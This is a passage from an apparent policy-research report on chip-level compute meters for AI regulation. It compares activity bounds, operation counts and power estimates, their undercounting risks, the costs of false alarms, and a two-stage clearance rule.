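How much a meter reveals depends on how detailed its readings are and how often it reports them. A single monthly total would reveal little beyond the amount of computing. Separate counts for each type of instruction would also show which number formats a developer used and whether the model relied on structured sparsity. Keeping the weight table off the chip has this disadvantage, because the meter must then report the separate counts. If the meter applied the weights itself and reported only the total, it would reveal less, but outsiders would find it harder to spot a wrong weight.

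Frequent activity readings can also reveal changes in a training run. In the run on 6,144 GB200s, utilization rose visibly whenever the team switched to BF16 alone, so a competitor with the same readings might have guessed that something had changed.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving a monitor access to more of a chip raises the risk of leaks and creates more targets for attack. They add that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race each other. They recommend disclosing only narrowly specified data to as few people as possible.

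### How close the meters are

Ansari places on-chip compute metering in the "requires R&D" category, the third of four readiness levels, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that sufficiently widespread deployment would take another four years. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

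The rating covers operation-counting hardware in general, so it doesn't show whether an activity meter would be ready sooner. Chips can already measure both quantities, which suggests that much of the remaining work is in security. If so, choosing the simpler meter might shorten the audit without making the launch much earlier.

Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest approach but the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them first for domestic regulation, where the companies that run the chips are cooperative, but favours a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure for international agreements. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. Nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip down.

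## How each meter could undercount

A total below a legal limit is reassuring only if the meter can't read low. For each design, that depends on several conditions that the chip's makers have to guarantee:

| Requirement | Activity bound | Operation count |
|---|---|---|
| The meter detects all matrix work | Needed | Needed |
| The meter runs without gaps | Needed | Needed |
| Little arithmetic happens outside the tensor cores | Needed | Needed |
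| Nobody can alter the signal or the stored total | Needed | Needed |
| The stored peak is the true maximum | Needed | Not needed |
| Every instruction and number format has the right weight | Not needed | Needed |

### Detecting all the work, all the time

The busy signal has to come on for every kind of matrix instruction and stay on until the tensor cores have finished. A counting meter has to detect each of these instructions individually.

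A counter's name doesn't always make clear what it leaves out. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* lists one rate for 64-bit matrix operations and another for 8-bit integer matrix operations. Neither rate includes arithmetic in the same format on the chip's ordinary units. A verifier who treated the 64-bit matrix rate as covering all of the chip's 64-bit work would undercount.

Gaps in the readings over time are just as serious. NVIDIA warns that its monitoring software can return zeros when a user requests frequent readings of metrics that the chip can't collect together. These zeros look the same as readings from an idle chip. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor activity reading averages over 30 seconds at most, so readings taken further apart don't give a true average for the whole interval.

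Another NVIDIA interface, GPM, comes closer to what a meter needs. It calculates its metrics from counters that run continuously, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*). But users can't read the raw counter values. A secure meter would have to run continuously and also report its raw total.

If a gap occurs anyway, the safe response is to assume that the chip worked at full speed throughout. Thirty missing minutes on an H100 would add 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP in a 16-bit format.

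### A peak that is truly the maximum

The stored peak has to be the one for the fastest number format the chip might use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an A100's peak for 8-bit integers is twice its 16-bit peak. A meter that used the 16-bit figure for everything could therefore miss half the operations in 8-bit work.

Separate counters for each format reduce the overstatement of 16-bit work, but the meter must then identify the format correctly or assume the fastest one when it can't.

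A peak estimate that is too low may go unnoticed in everyday readings. With the faulty estimate of 3,786 FLOP per cycle for an H100, whose true figure is 4,096, the meter undercounts only when the tensor cores run above 92% of their full rate while active. It takes a well-tuned job to exceed that rate, as in Pedersen and colleagues' H100 tests, where the tensor cores ran at almost their full rate whenever they were active. A test of the peak should therefore use the most efficient program available.

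Inspectors could also check the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing a chip with known reference chips or, for a more precise answer, removing its layers and scanning them.

### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

The figure of 99.8% for the share of matrix multiplication comes from Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*. They divided the work of training one transformer layer into three classes:

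| Type of work | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization, which rescales groups of numbers | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Steps that treat each number separately | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The last two classes take up 39% of the time because the chip spends most of that time moving data, but they contribute almost nothing to the FLOP total. If a training run had the same mix and executed 10^25 FLOP, a meter on the tensor cores would miss about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

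However, the 99.8% figure comes from a single layer of BERT-large, an early language model, processing eight texts of 512 tokens at a time. The model represents each token by 1,024 numbers. Multiplying by a matrix of that width takes 2,048 operations for every number in the result, whereas adding a constant takes one. Matrix multiplication should therefore account for most of the operations in any wide transformer, but its share could be lower in a narrow one, or in a model that replaces some of the matrix multiplications with other arithmetic. The model NVIDIA trained on 6,144 GB200s combined transformer layers with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, and the 99.8% figure doesn't cover Mamba layers.

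Pedersen and colleagues consider the omission negligible and point out that the standard definitions of MFU also count only matrix multiplications. The omission is reasonable for finding wasted chip time, but California's threshold covers integer and floating-point operations in general, so a regulator would want someone to measure the omitted share again for each new type of model. The regulator also can't rely on the activity bound being loose enough to cover the missing work. In the H100 tests, the bound exceeded the executed matrix operations by only about 0.1% for some formats, which is less than the 0.2% that a tensor-core meter would miss.

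The speed of the ordinary units limits how much floating-point arithmetic the meter could miss. On an H100, they run 16-bit arithmetic at about an eighth of the tensor cores' speed, or 512 FLOP per SM per cycle. A meter could cover both kinds of unit by adding that amount for every cycle, but its reading would be higher. In the running example, with 132 SMs at 1,352 MHz for one second, this would add 91 trillion FLOP to the per-SM reading of 183 trillion, an increase of about half.

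A tighter solution is to give the ordinary units their own busy signals and peak rates. NVIDIA's existing counters for these units would be a starting point, although the 32-bit counter also counts integer work.

A counting meter has the same blind spot if it sits inside the tensor cores instead of the instruction scheduler.

### A weight for every instruction

The counting meter doesn't need a peak rate, but it needs the right weight for every matrix instruction in every format. Let w_k be the true weight of instruction type k, v_k the weight the meter uses and n_k the number of times the chip executes it. The error in the reading is

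sum((v_k − w_k) × n_k).

Each term can be positive or negative. If the table has no entry for an instruction, v_k is zero and the meter counts none of that instruction's arithmetic. Suppose a training run executes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a quarter of them use an instruction missing from the table. The meter would report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Researchers often use one weight for a whole chip generation. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, checks its estimates of arithmetic on a desktop graphics card because the small devices lack some of the counters. It multiplies Nsight Compute's tensor reading by 2,048, a factor chosen for the A100's generation. By the 2MNK rule, this is correct for a 16×8×8 instruction but counts only half the operations in a 16×8×16 one. The researchers could choose a factor to suit the programs they were testing,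 but a meter has to handle any program.

A meter that gives unknown instructions the largest weight in its table can still undercount if the table comes from an older chip. The largest A100 weight listed earlier is 4,096 FLOP, but an FP16 instruction on the H100 performs 524,288, or 128 times as much.

A chip's matrix instructions are largely fixed when it leaves the factory, so its designers can list them all and test the counting meter on each one. The risk of undercounting is greatest when they reuse an instruction table for the next generation of chips or overlook a rarely used instruction. The old Intel counter that read zero for some programs shows that such omissions can reach finished products.

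### Why inefficiency can't lower the bound

The activity design avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know what the tensor cores did in each busy cycle. Let u be the average share of their full rate at which they worked while active. With p as the peak per cycle and a as the number of active SM cycles, the executed operations E and the activity bound B are

E = u × p × a

B = p × a = E / u.

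B can't be less than E, because u can't be greater than 1. The verifier doesn't have to know u or anything else about how well the developer used the chip.

For the example training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the bound would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the tensor cores always worked at full rate while active, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP if they worked at 60% of full rate. Both are above the EU's threshold. Poor software, awkward matrix shapes and waiting for data can all lower u, but that only raises the bound relative to the work done.

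A new matrix instruction doesn't change this argument, provided it uses the same metered units and doesn't exceed p operations per cycle. The counting meter would need another weight for it. The activity meter's main advantage against undercounting is that not knowing the workload can make its reading too high but not too low.

The advantage disappears if p is wrong. If p were set at half its true value, the reading would be too low whenever the tensor cores ran at more than half their full rate while active. The activity meter therefore still requires some knowledge of the hardware.

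Test results don't always match the guarantee. After the correction for padding, the GB200 readings were about one percentage point too low. Pedersen and colleagues think the overhead of sampling the counters so often probably caused this. A secure meter would need a similar test without that overhead, to rule out a fault in the activity counter.

### When tampering defeats both meters

Both meters can undercount if someone can suppress the signal or lower the stored total. Multiplying peak throughput by active time no longer guarantees an upper bound if the number of active cycles is false, and an operation counter misses instructions that never reach it, even if its weights are correct. Kimpson and colleagues note that on-chip measurements depend on tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring firmware, which don't yet exist.

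Ansari argues that meters should be tamper-evident, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than impossible to defeat. An inspector who found signs of tampering could discard the reading and assume that the chip had run at full speed since the last inspection. For an H100 last inspected 30 days earlier, that would mean assuming about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a 16-bit format.

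### Estimates from power

Estimates based on electricity use don't have the activity bound's one-sided error. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power use as

P = r × F + P_0

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P_0 is the power used for everything else. A power meter measures only P. To work out F, an inspector has to assume values for r and P_0, and both can vary.

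On an A100, total energy per operation ranged from 0.786 trillionths of a joule for 8-bit operations on zeros to 19.5 for the most demanding 32-bit case. For 16-bit matrix multiplication alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, so a chip that used 1,000 joules on that work could have done anywhere from 457 to 909 trillion operations. The midpoint of that energy range gives an estimate of 608 trillion, which could be a third too low or too high.

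A chip's power use depends on the numbers it multiplies, because they affect how many transistors switch. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power use differed by up to 67% for the same program and matrix size. In that experiment, the chip reached 19.4 TFLOP/s when the matrices held fixed values and 18.6 when they held random ones (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). The random matrices took 67% more power, and so about 74% more energy per operation. An estimator calibrated on random matrices would therefore read 43% too low for fixed ones, and one calibrated on fixed matrices would read 74% too high for random ones.

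Gregersen and colleagues (2024), whose work the Olmo-core paper summarises, changed the values in matrix multiplications and saw power vary by almost 40%. In their main A100 tests, the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. An activity meter should give nearly the same reading whatever the values, because the chip performs the same multiplication.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says r can be chosen by assuming that the user wants the highest possible throughput. The activity bound requires no such assumption about how well someone uses the chip. Throughput also depends on conditions in the data centre. Meta saw it vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

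An inspector could try to set an upper bound on the number of operations by dividing the energy used by the lowest possible energy per operation. With 0.786 as the minimum, this would overstate the count for the most demanding 32-bit work 25-fold. The minimum would also be uncertain, because it comes from measurements of one chip, not from a fixed limit in the circuit. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's voltage, which they estimate can change energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

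Inspectors can install power meters outside the chip, so they don't have to trust its circuits. But the readings are much less reliable when someone tries to distort them. In one 2026 experiment that made estimates from power and other external signals, the median error rose from 10.4% to about 25% under adversarial workloads.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could fail to rule out on an A100. In the worst case, the amount was between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format. With extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the upper figure fell to as little as 0.059.

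## What overestimation costs inefficient but harmless workloads

The drawback of the activity bound's guarantee is that it can greatly overestimate usage for someone whose chips are occupied but do little arithmetic. A cruder meter that multiplies rated peak throughput by running time can overestimate it even more.

Tensor-core activity and utilization, the arithmetic done as a share of rated peak, can differ widely for the same work.

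### Why an occupied chip may do little arithmetic

A language model processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, which leaves the tensor cores idle during the read.

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, tested an H100 NVL, a version of the chip with a 16-bit peak of 835 TFLOP/s. Its memory delivers 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can do about 214 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token uses each 16-bit parameter for one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP for two bytes read, or one FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the chip to at most 1/214 of its peak, or 0.47%, during generation. Processing a 2,000-token prompt uses each parameter 2,000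 times per read, which is enough to keep the tensor cores busy.

Services raise this limit by answering several requests together in a batch. With a batch of 32, the chip does 32 times as much work each time it reads a parameter, and the limit rises to 15% of peak. But larger batches slow down each user's answer, so services can't increase the batch size indefinitely.

Larger batches also do little to make attention more efficient. All requests share the model's parameters, but each has its own stored data about its earlier tokens, so every added request brings more data to read. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SLIM*, running the language model Mistral-7B on H100s. When they raised the batch size from 4 to 258, attention stayed at just under 4 FLOP per byte read. Their chips could read 1.62 trillion bytes per second, which limits attention to about 6.4 TFLOP/s. The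 highest speed they measured for attention was 5.89 TFLOP/s, or 0.6% of the chip's rated 989 TFLOP/s.

### Measurements of text generation

Siavashi and colleagues ran four language models and recorded how busy the chip was during the main matrix multiplications. Their counter measures the busiest part of each SM, which they take to be the tensor cores for this work. It averaged 92.0% of its maximum during prompt processing and 7.9% during generation in batches of one to eight.

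Even 7.9% overstates the required arithmetic, because the H100's 16-bit matrix instructions process at least 64 rows at a time. Each request supplies one row per token, so a batch of one leaves 63 rows of zeros. In one such multiplication, the counter read 6.9%, but the researchers calculated from the share of rows in use that the useful arithmetic was 0.11% of peak, or 64 times less. They didn't count the useful operations directly, but the memory limit of 0.47% also implies that the reading was at least 14 times too high.

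The gap narrows with larger batches but doesn't close. With a batch of 32, the counter reached about 72% for one model. The memory limit at that size is 15%, so the reading was still more than four times the required arithmetic.

A meter that counts executed operations would also count those on the rows of zeros added as padding. Padding adds only a few percent to the count for large matrices, but it could make up most of the count in text generation with small batches.

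Recasens and colleagues found that tensor-core activity averaged below 30% in every test over the whole generation phase, including attention. Memory ran at close to 80% of its maximum speed. Generation took most of the running time. Longer prompts added less than two seconds, but generating 2,048 tokens brought the total to 26 seconds.

A running-time meter would treat prompt processing and text generation alike. Even a power meter can partly distinguish them. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 drew 90% of its rated power during prompt processing and 34% while generating text in small batches.

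### Recommendation models and scientific computing

Recommendation models, which choose the adverts or videos a user sees, often have low utilization even in training. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, reports 3–15% MFU for these models, compared with 40–60% for language models. Recommendation models combine many different kinds of input, such as a user's age and recent clicks, and represent each with a short list of numbers. The resulting matrices are small and irregular, and the chip spends much of its time moving data.

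*EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a video-ranking model trained on six NVIDIA A800s at 1.43% MFU, or about 4.5 TFLOP/s per chip out of a rated 312. Model size makes a large difference. In *TurboGR* (2026), MFU was 0.43% for a recommendation model with 170,000 parameters and 34% for one with 84 million parameters that also read longer user histories.

All these figures are based on required operations. The papers don't report tensor-core activity for the same jobs, so they show how much a running-time meter would overstate the work, but not how much an activity meter would.

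Much scientific computing hardly uses the tensor cores. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied 75,703 jobs that ran on A100s in the Perlmutter supercomputer in March 2025. They classified 81% as limited by memory. The largest group, 44% of all jobs, used only the ordinary 64-bit units. In that group, a program was running on the chip 36% of the time on average, so a running-time meter would have recorded 36% of the rated peak, while a tensor-core meter would have recorded almost nothing.

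Another 18% of jobs used both the 64-bit units and the tensor cores. A tensor-core meter would record part of their work and could greatly overstate that part if it assumed the fastest number format.

High readings are common in this field even when they are a poor measure of the arithmetic performed. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,322 Perlmutter jobs that ran VASP, a materials-science program. At least 90% of them had a peak reading of 82% or more on the running-program counter, but a peak reading doesn't show how long the chip stayed occupied.

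### Ten thousand chips generating text for a year

Some services now put prompt processing and generation on separate groups of chips, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, so a chip may do nothing but generate text. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s this way all year, and they execute operations at 5% of their rated 16-bit peak. A meter that multiplies running time by rated peak would give

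10,000 × 989.4 × 10^12 × 31,536,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The reading would pass 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a training run, after 117 days. The chips would actually execute 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the year and would take more than six years to reach 10^26.

A per-SM activity meter would give a reading somewhere in between, depending on how often the tensor cores were busy:

| Meter | Reading after one year, FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 |
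|---|---|---|
| Running time × rated peak | 3.1 × 10^26 | 117 days |
| Per-SM active cycles, tensor cores busy 30% of the time | 9.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 years |
| Per-SM active cycles, tensor cores busy 10% of the time | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Executed operations | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 years |

The activity rows assume the maximum clock rate, so a slower clock would lower them further. The 30% row is a cautious choice because activity stayed below that level in all of Recasens and colleagues' tests. The implied overcount factor is 6 for the 30% row and 2 for the 10% row.

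The true factor could be smaller. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests on H100s, the tensor cores worked at almost full rate whenever they were active. If that also held for text generation, the cores would be active only slightly more than 5% of the time, and the activity bound would nearly match the executed count. But those tests used matrices with randomly chosen dimensions, not the very thin ones that text generation produces. Someone would have to measure the factor for text generation before a regulator relied on it.

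Counting each SM separately matters less here than it did for the small matrices in earlier examples. Siavashi and colleagues found that the main matrix multiplications in text generation used between 80 and 132 of the chip's 132 SMs, so assuming that all 132 were busy would inflate a meter's count by at most 65%. Most of the improvement over a running-time meter comes from excluding the cycles in which the tensor cores wait for memory.

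A more exact meter wouldn't prevent every false alarm. The company's metered total would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 12 days if estimated from running time, and in 234 days if executed operations were counted. The company hasn't trained anything, but neither meter distinguishes inference from training. If half the executed operations were padding, the workload would have needed only 7.8 × 10^24 operations for the year, which is below the threshold.

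### What false alarms cost

The most direct harm from overestimation is a needless investigation. The company would have to prove that its chips were answering users and not training a model, and might have to show inspectors customer records or proprietary software to do it. The regulator would also spend staff time on the investigation.

Such alarms could begin well before the limit. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. If a provider converted chip-hours to operations at rated peak and set a warning at half of 10^26, the text-generation company would trigger it after 58 days. Chip-hours can also include chips that the customer never used, which a meter on the chips would leave out. On Perlmutter, which assigns chips in groups of four, Cankur and colleagues found that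 12% of four-chip jobs left three chips idle throughout.

Overestimation can also stop harmless work if a chip runs on an allowance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure counter could make a chip request a new licence when the count reaches an upper limit. An allowance of 1.56 × 10^21 FLOP would last one H100 a year at 5% of peak if the meter counted executed operations, but only 18 days if it measured running time. The owner would then need about 20 licences a year instead of one, and any delay in issuing them would interrupt the service.

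Owners might redesign harmless software to avoid these problems, and sometimes this would save money anyway. Hou and colleagues raised the MFU of their recommendation models from 17% to 37% on NVIDIA B200s by changing the architecture, so the same required arithmetic takes less than half the chip time. But that was a project at one of the world's largest companies, on models that earn advertising revenue. A university group with one unusual program may not have anyone who can do similar work.

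Text generation is harder to change. Siavashi and colleagues examined how NVIDIA's matrix library divides up the work and found that no choice of block size would avoid the 64-row minimum. They mention FlashDecoding++, specialized software that pads to eight rows instead, and methods that process several possible next tokens together. A company could also use larger batches to improve its meter reading, but its users would wait longer for answers.

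A tensor-core meter could discourage a useful improvement. Cankur and colleagues suggest that some 64-bit scientific programs would run better if they did part of their work in shorter formats on the tensor cores. A tensor-core meter would record almost no arithmetic for such a program before this change and a substantial amount after it, while a running-time meter would record less after the change if the program finished sooner.

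False alarms also make real ones easier to overlook. Suppose that two of 1,000 sites are secretly training models above the limit. If a running-time meter flags both of them and 200 harmless sites, about 1% of the alarms are real. If a tighter activity bound reduces the harmless alarms to 20, one alarm in 11 is real. Inspectors could then examine each case more thoroughly and would have less reason to assume that the next flagged site was only running a chatbot.

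Software could help sort the alarms. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, but if the classifiers wrongly labelled 5% of harmless sites as training, they would reduce 200 false alarms to 10. Nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work, which the two secret training sites would have a strong reason to do.

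### Raising the limit

A regulator could raise the limit to allow for typical inefficiency. Suppose it wants to catch any run that executes more than L operations and assumes that chips work at 40% of rated peak. It would then set the limit on a running-time meter at L / 0.4, or 2.5L.

If a run's actual utilization is u, it executes u × 2.5L operations before the alarm goes off. For an intended limit of 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

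| Utilization | Operations executed when the alarm goes off | Share of intended limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 × 10^24 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 5 × 10^24 | 50% |
| 40% | 1 × 10^25 | 100% |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 150% |

Under the higher limit, a run at 60% of peak throughput can execute 1.5 times the intended amount without setting off the alarm. Hou and colleagues give 40–60% as the range for language models, so 60% is achievable. The text-generation company's harmless workload would still trigger the alarm after executing an eighth of the intended limit.

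Choosing a better average wouldn't solve this, because utilization varies too much, even within one project. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, MFU was 21% during the steady part of pre-training, 18% across pre-training with restarts included, and 13.7% in a later stage with longer texts. Among the NVIDIA training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied, those on 1,536 chips averaged 12.4% and those on 1,024 chips averaged 35.0%. A limit based on the overall average of 25% would let a job at 35% do 1.4 times the intended work.

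The developer also has some control over utilization. If the regulator publishes an assumption of 40% utilization, a developer who wants to exceed the limit has a reason to improve its software and reach 60%. Users with the lowest utilization need the allowance most, but they are often the least able to make such improvements.

Even a discount based on the chip's physical limits might be too large for some chips or workloads. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average clock of 1,352 MHz on a busy H100, which would cap its arithmetic at 74% of rated peak. But a chip with better cooling, or one working on numbers that take less power to multiply, might run faster.

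Discounting an activity bound is even harder to justify. A 20% discount would correct exactly for an overcount factor of 1.25, but efficient matrix multiplication on an H100 has a factor close to 1. A training run that executed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore get a discounted reading of about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. A fixed discount preserves the guarantee only if every possible workload has an overcount factor at least as large as the one the discount corrects for, and large training runs are likely to have some of the smallest factors.

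The regulator could instead apply a low rate to chips used for inference and a higher one to chips used for training. The estimate would then depend on the developer's account of what each chip was doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a facility's computing is inference when the whole facility is training one model. If the regulator credited inference chips with 5% of peak and training chips with 40%, it would estimate an average of 12%, which would be 3.3 times too low if all the chips were training at 40%. Petrie and Aarne note that monitoring the connections between chips could sometimes reveal the false claim, but that requires more than a FLOP meter.

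### When a high reading does little harm

Overestimation matters much less for users who are far below the limit. Running at rated peak without a break, 320 H100s would need a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 3,200 would need a year to reach 10^26. A laboratory could therefore run 100 H100s all year and stay below a third of the EU's threshold even under the crudest meter, so the regulator wouldn't need to know how efficient the laboratory's software was.

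A large gap between two thresholds can also keep an overestimate from making a harmless job look like a banned one. In the draft treaty, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP and the ban on training starts at 10^24. If a meter overstates the work 20-fold, it will show less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP for a job that executes less than 10^22. The job may be monitored unnecessarily, but its reading will stay below the ban threshold.

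However, the margin has to cover the worst overcount. At a batch size of one, text generation on the H100 NVL requires at most 0.47% of peak arithmetic, so a running-time meter would overstate the required operations more than 200-fold. An error that large could put a job's metered total above the ban limit when its true total is below the monitoring threshold.

What happens after an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If a high reading only starts a review, the owner can respond with other evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, lets others verify that record, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

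A tighter meter reduces how much the owner has to explain. The text-generation company's running-time reading was 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would have to account for at least 68% of its chip-hours to show that its unexplained work was below 10^26 FLOP, and about 97% to show that it was below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With a per-SM activity bound of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have to explain any work for the 10^26 threshold, and would have to account for 68% of the recorded work for the EU's.

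The case for tolerating overestimation is therefore strong for a reporting rule with a high threshold. But it assumes that reviews are quick, inspectors can keep the company's information confidential, and the chips keep working during the review.

### Automatic shutdowns and low limits

An automatic shutdown stops the work before anyone reviews the reading. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-proof caps that could halt a training run when it is about to exceed its authorized compute. Suppose the text-generation company's 10,000 H100s each have a cap of 10^22 FLOP, or 10^26 in total. If the caps relied on running time to estimate operations, all the chips would reach them after 117 days of equal use, and the whole service would stop even though each chip had executed only 5% of its allowance.

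Caps on individual chips can also fail to stop the runs they target. The proposal acknowledges that a developer could split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. With enough spare chips, the developer might avoid a shutdown that an honest but inefficient service could not avoid.

Low limits cause trouble even without a shutdown, because small users are no longer far below them. Sixteen H100s generating text at 5% of peak would take 146 days to execute 10^22 operations and 40 years to execute 10^24. A running-time meter would count them as running at rated peak, and so would record 10^22 operations after about a week and 10^24 after about two years.

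The draft treaty avoids some of these cases by allowing up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It also restricts training, not text generation with existing models, so a high reading alone wouldn't show a violation. But inspectors would still have to work out what the chips in monitored facilities had been doing, and an inflated reading would give them more to check. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips partly because finer-grained control would let more chips do safe work with fewer inspections.

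## Using a bound and a count together

A regulator can clear most operators with the activity bound and ask for more evidence only when a workload's bound is above the limit.

### The two-stage rule

Let L be the legal limit, B the total of the activity bounds on all the chips that took part in a workload, and C the total of their executed-operation counts. The rule is then:

1. If B is no higher than L, the regulator clears the workload.
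2. If B is higher than L, the operator may submit C, or records of what the chips were doing. The regulator clears the workload if this evidence brings the total down to L or below. Otherwise the case stays open.

The first stage is safe because the chips can't have executed more than B operations. However, B can be too low if the law also counts the multiplications that structured sparsity skips.

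Most operators would never reach the second stage, so the regulator could put off checking an instruction's weight until that instruction appears in a disputed workload. Operators who never reach the second stage could also keep their detailed counts private.

The chips would still need both kinds of counter. An operator may not know at the start of a run whether the bound will exceed the limit, and nobody can count the operations afterwards, so the operation counter has to run from the beginning even if nobody reads it.

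In the second stage, a missing weight could again make the count too low. In the earlier example, a run executed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the faulty count of 9 × 10^24 would have put it below the EU's threshold. The regulator would also have a bound of at least 1.2 × 10^25, a third higher than the count. A gap that large in an efficient training run would need an explanation. A count higher than the bound would mean that at least one of the meters was faulty.

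### A cleared case, a rebutted case and an unresolved case

One of the examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a language model with one billion parameters, whose training took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Even the crudest bound, running time multiplied by the rated 16-bit peak, is enough to clear it:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

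This bound is about an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the regulator didn't know the number format and used the FP8 peak, the bound would be 2.6 × 10^24, still well below the threshold. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and estimated 6.5 × 10^23, but the regulator could conclude that the model is below the threshold without that assumption.

As an example of a rebutted case, suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 on H100s whose activity meters have a single counter for all formats. The bound has to be calculated from the FP8 peak, so it is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that executes 7 × 10^24. The developer submits the executed-operation count, and the regulator clears the run. The true total would be above the threshold only if the count missed more than 30% of the operations. Separate cycle counts for each format would also have settled this case, without an operation count.

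Because of recomputation, a bound and a count together can still leave it unclear whether a training run exceeds a legal threshold. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that claims a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated many intermediate results to save memory. If the activity bound is 1.6 × 10^25, both the bound and the count exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines let developers leave out recomputation, so if the operator is right, the run is exactly at the threshold and the presumption doesn't apply.

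The operator would have to account for all of the extra 5 × 10^24 operations. Recalculating every forward pass once adds a third to the required operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24 here. The other 1.7 × 10^24 could come from padding, repeating work after crashes or recalculating some results more than once, but it could also come from training that the operator didn't declare. The meters would read the same either way, so the question can't be settled until the operator provides better records.

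### Checking declared work against executed work

A developer could hide a second training run in the gap by training the first model efficiently, claiming to have used recomputation, and putting the extra 5 × 10^24 operations toward another model. That is five times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the two quantities model FLOP and hardware FLOP. A verifier who compares declared model FLOP with a meter's hardware FLOP will find a gap even when the operator is honest.

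Rerunning part of the job could help explain the gap. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the operator saves copies of the model during training, along with the data, settings and random seed needed to reproduce the run. A verifier could then repeat short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the verifier also counted the operations in each segment, it could measure how much recomputation the declared program does. For example, if the repeated segments executed 1.5 times the required operations and the original chips' counts for those segments matched, the operator's explanation would be much more convincing.

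But the verifier needs access to the developer's code and model to do this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and they think a data centre that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

An operator could instead show that some of its chips couldn't have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could answer users' questions in text, but couldn't efficiently exchange the data needed to train a model together. The verifier could exclude the groups' readings from the total without knowing how much recomputation they did. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken this evidence.

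The regulator also has to decide how to treat an operator while a case is unresolved. EU law has a similar procedure, although it concerns the model's capabilities and risks, not the amount of computation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most capable or doesn't pose systemic risk. The extra obligations end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

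A two-stage metering rule could work in the same way and treat unresolved workloads as above the limit. That would be reasonable if exceeding the limit only led to paperwork and safety testing, but it could cause large losses if the rule also stopped the chips.

### The EU's two estimation methods

The EU doesn't use chip meters, but the annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways for developers to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method is

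C = N × L × H × U

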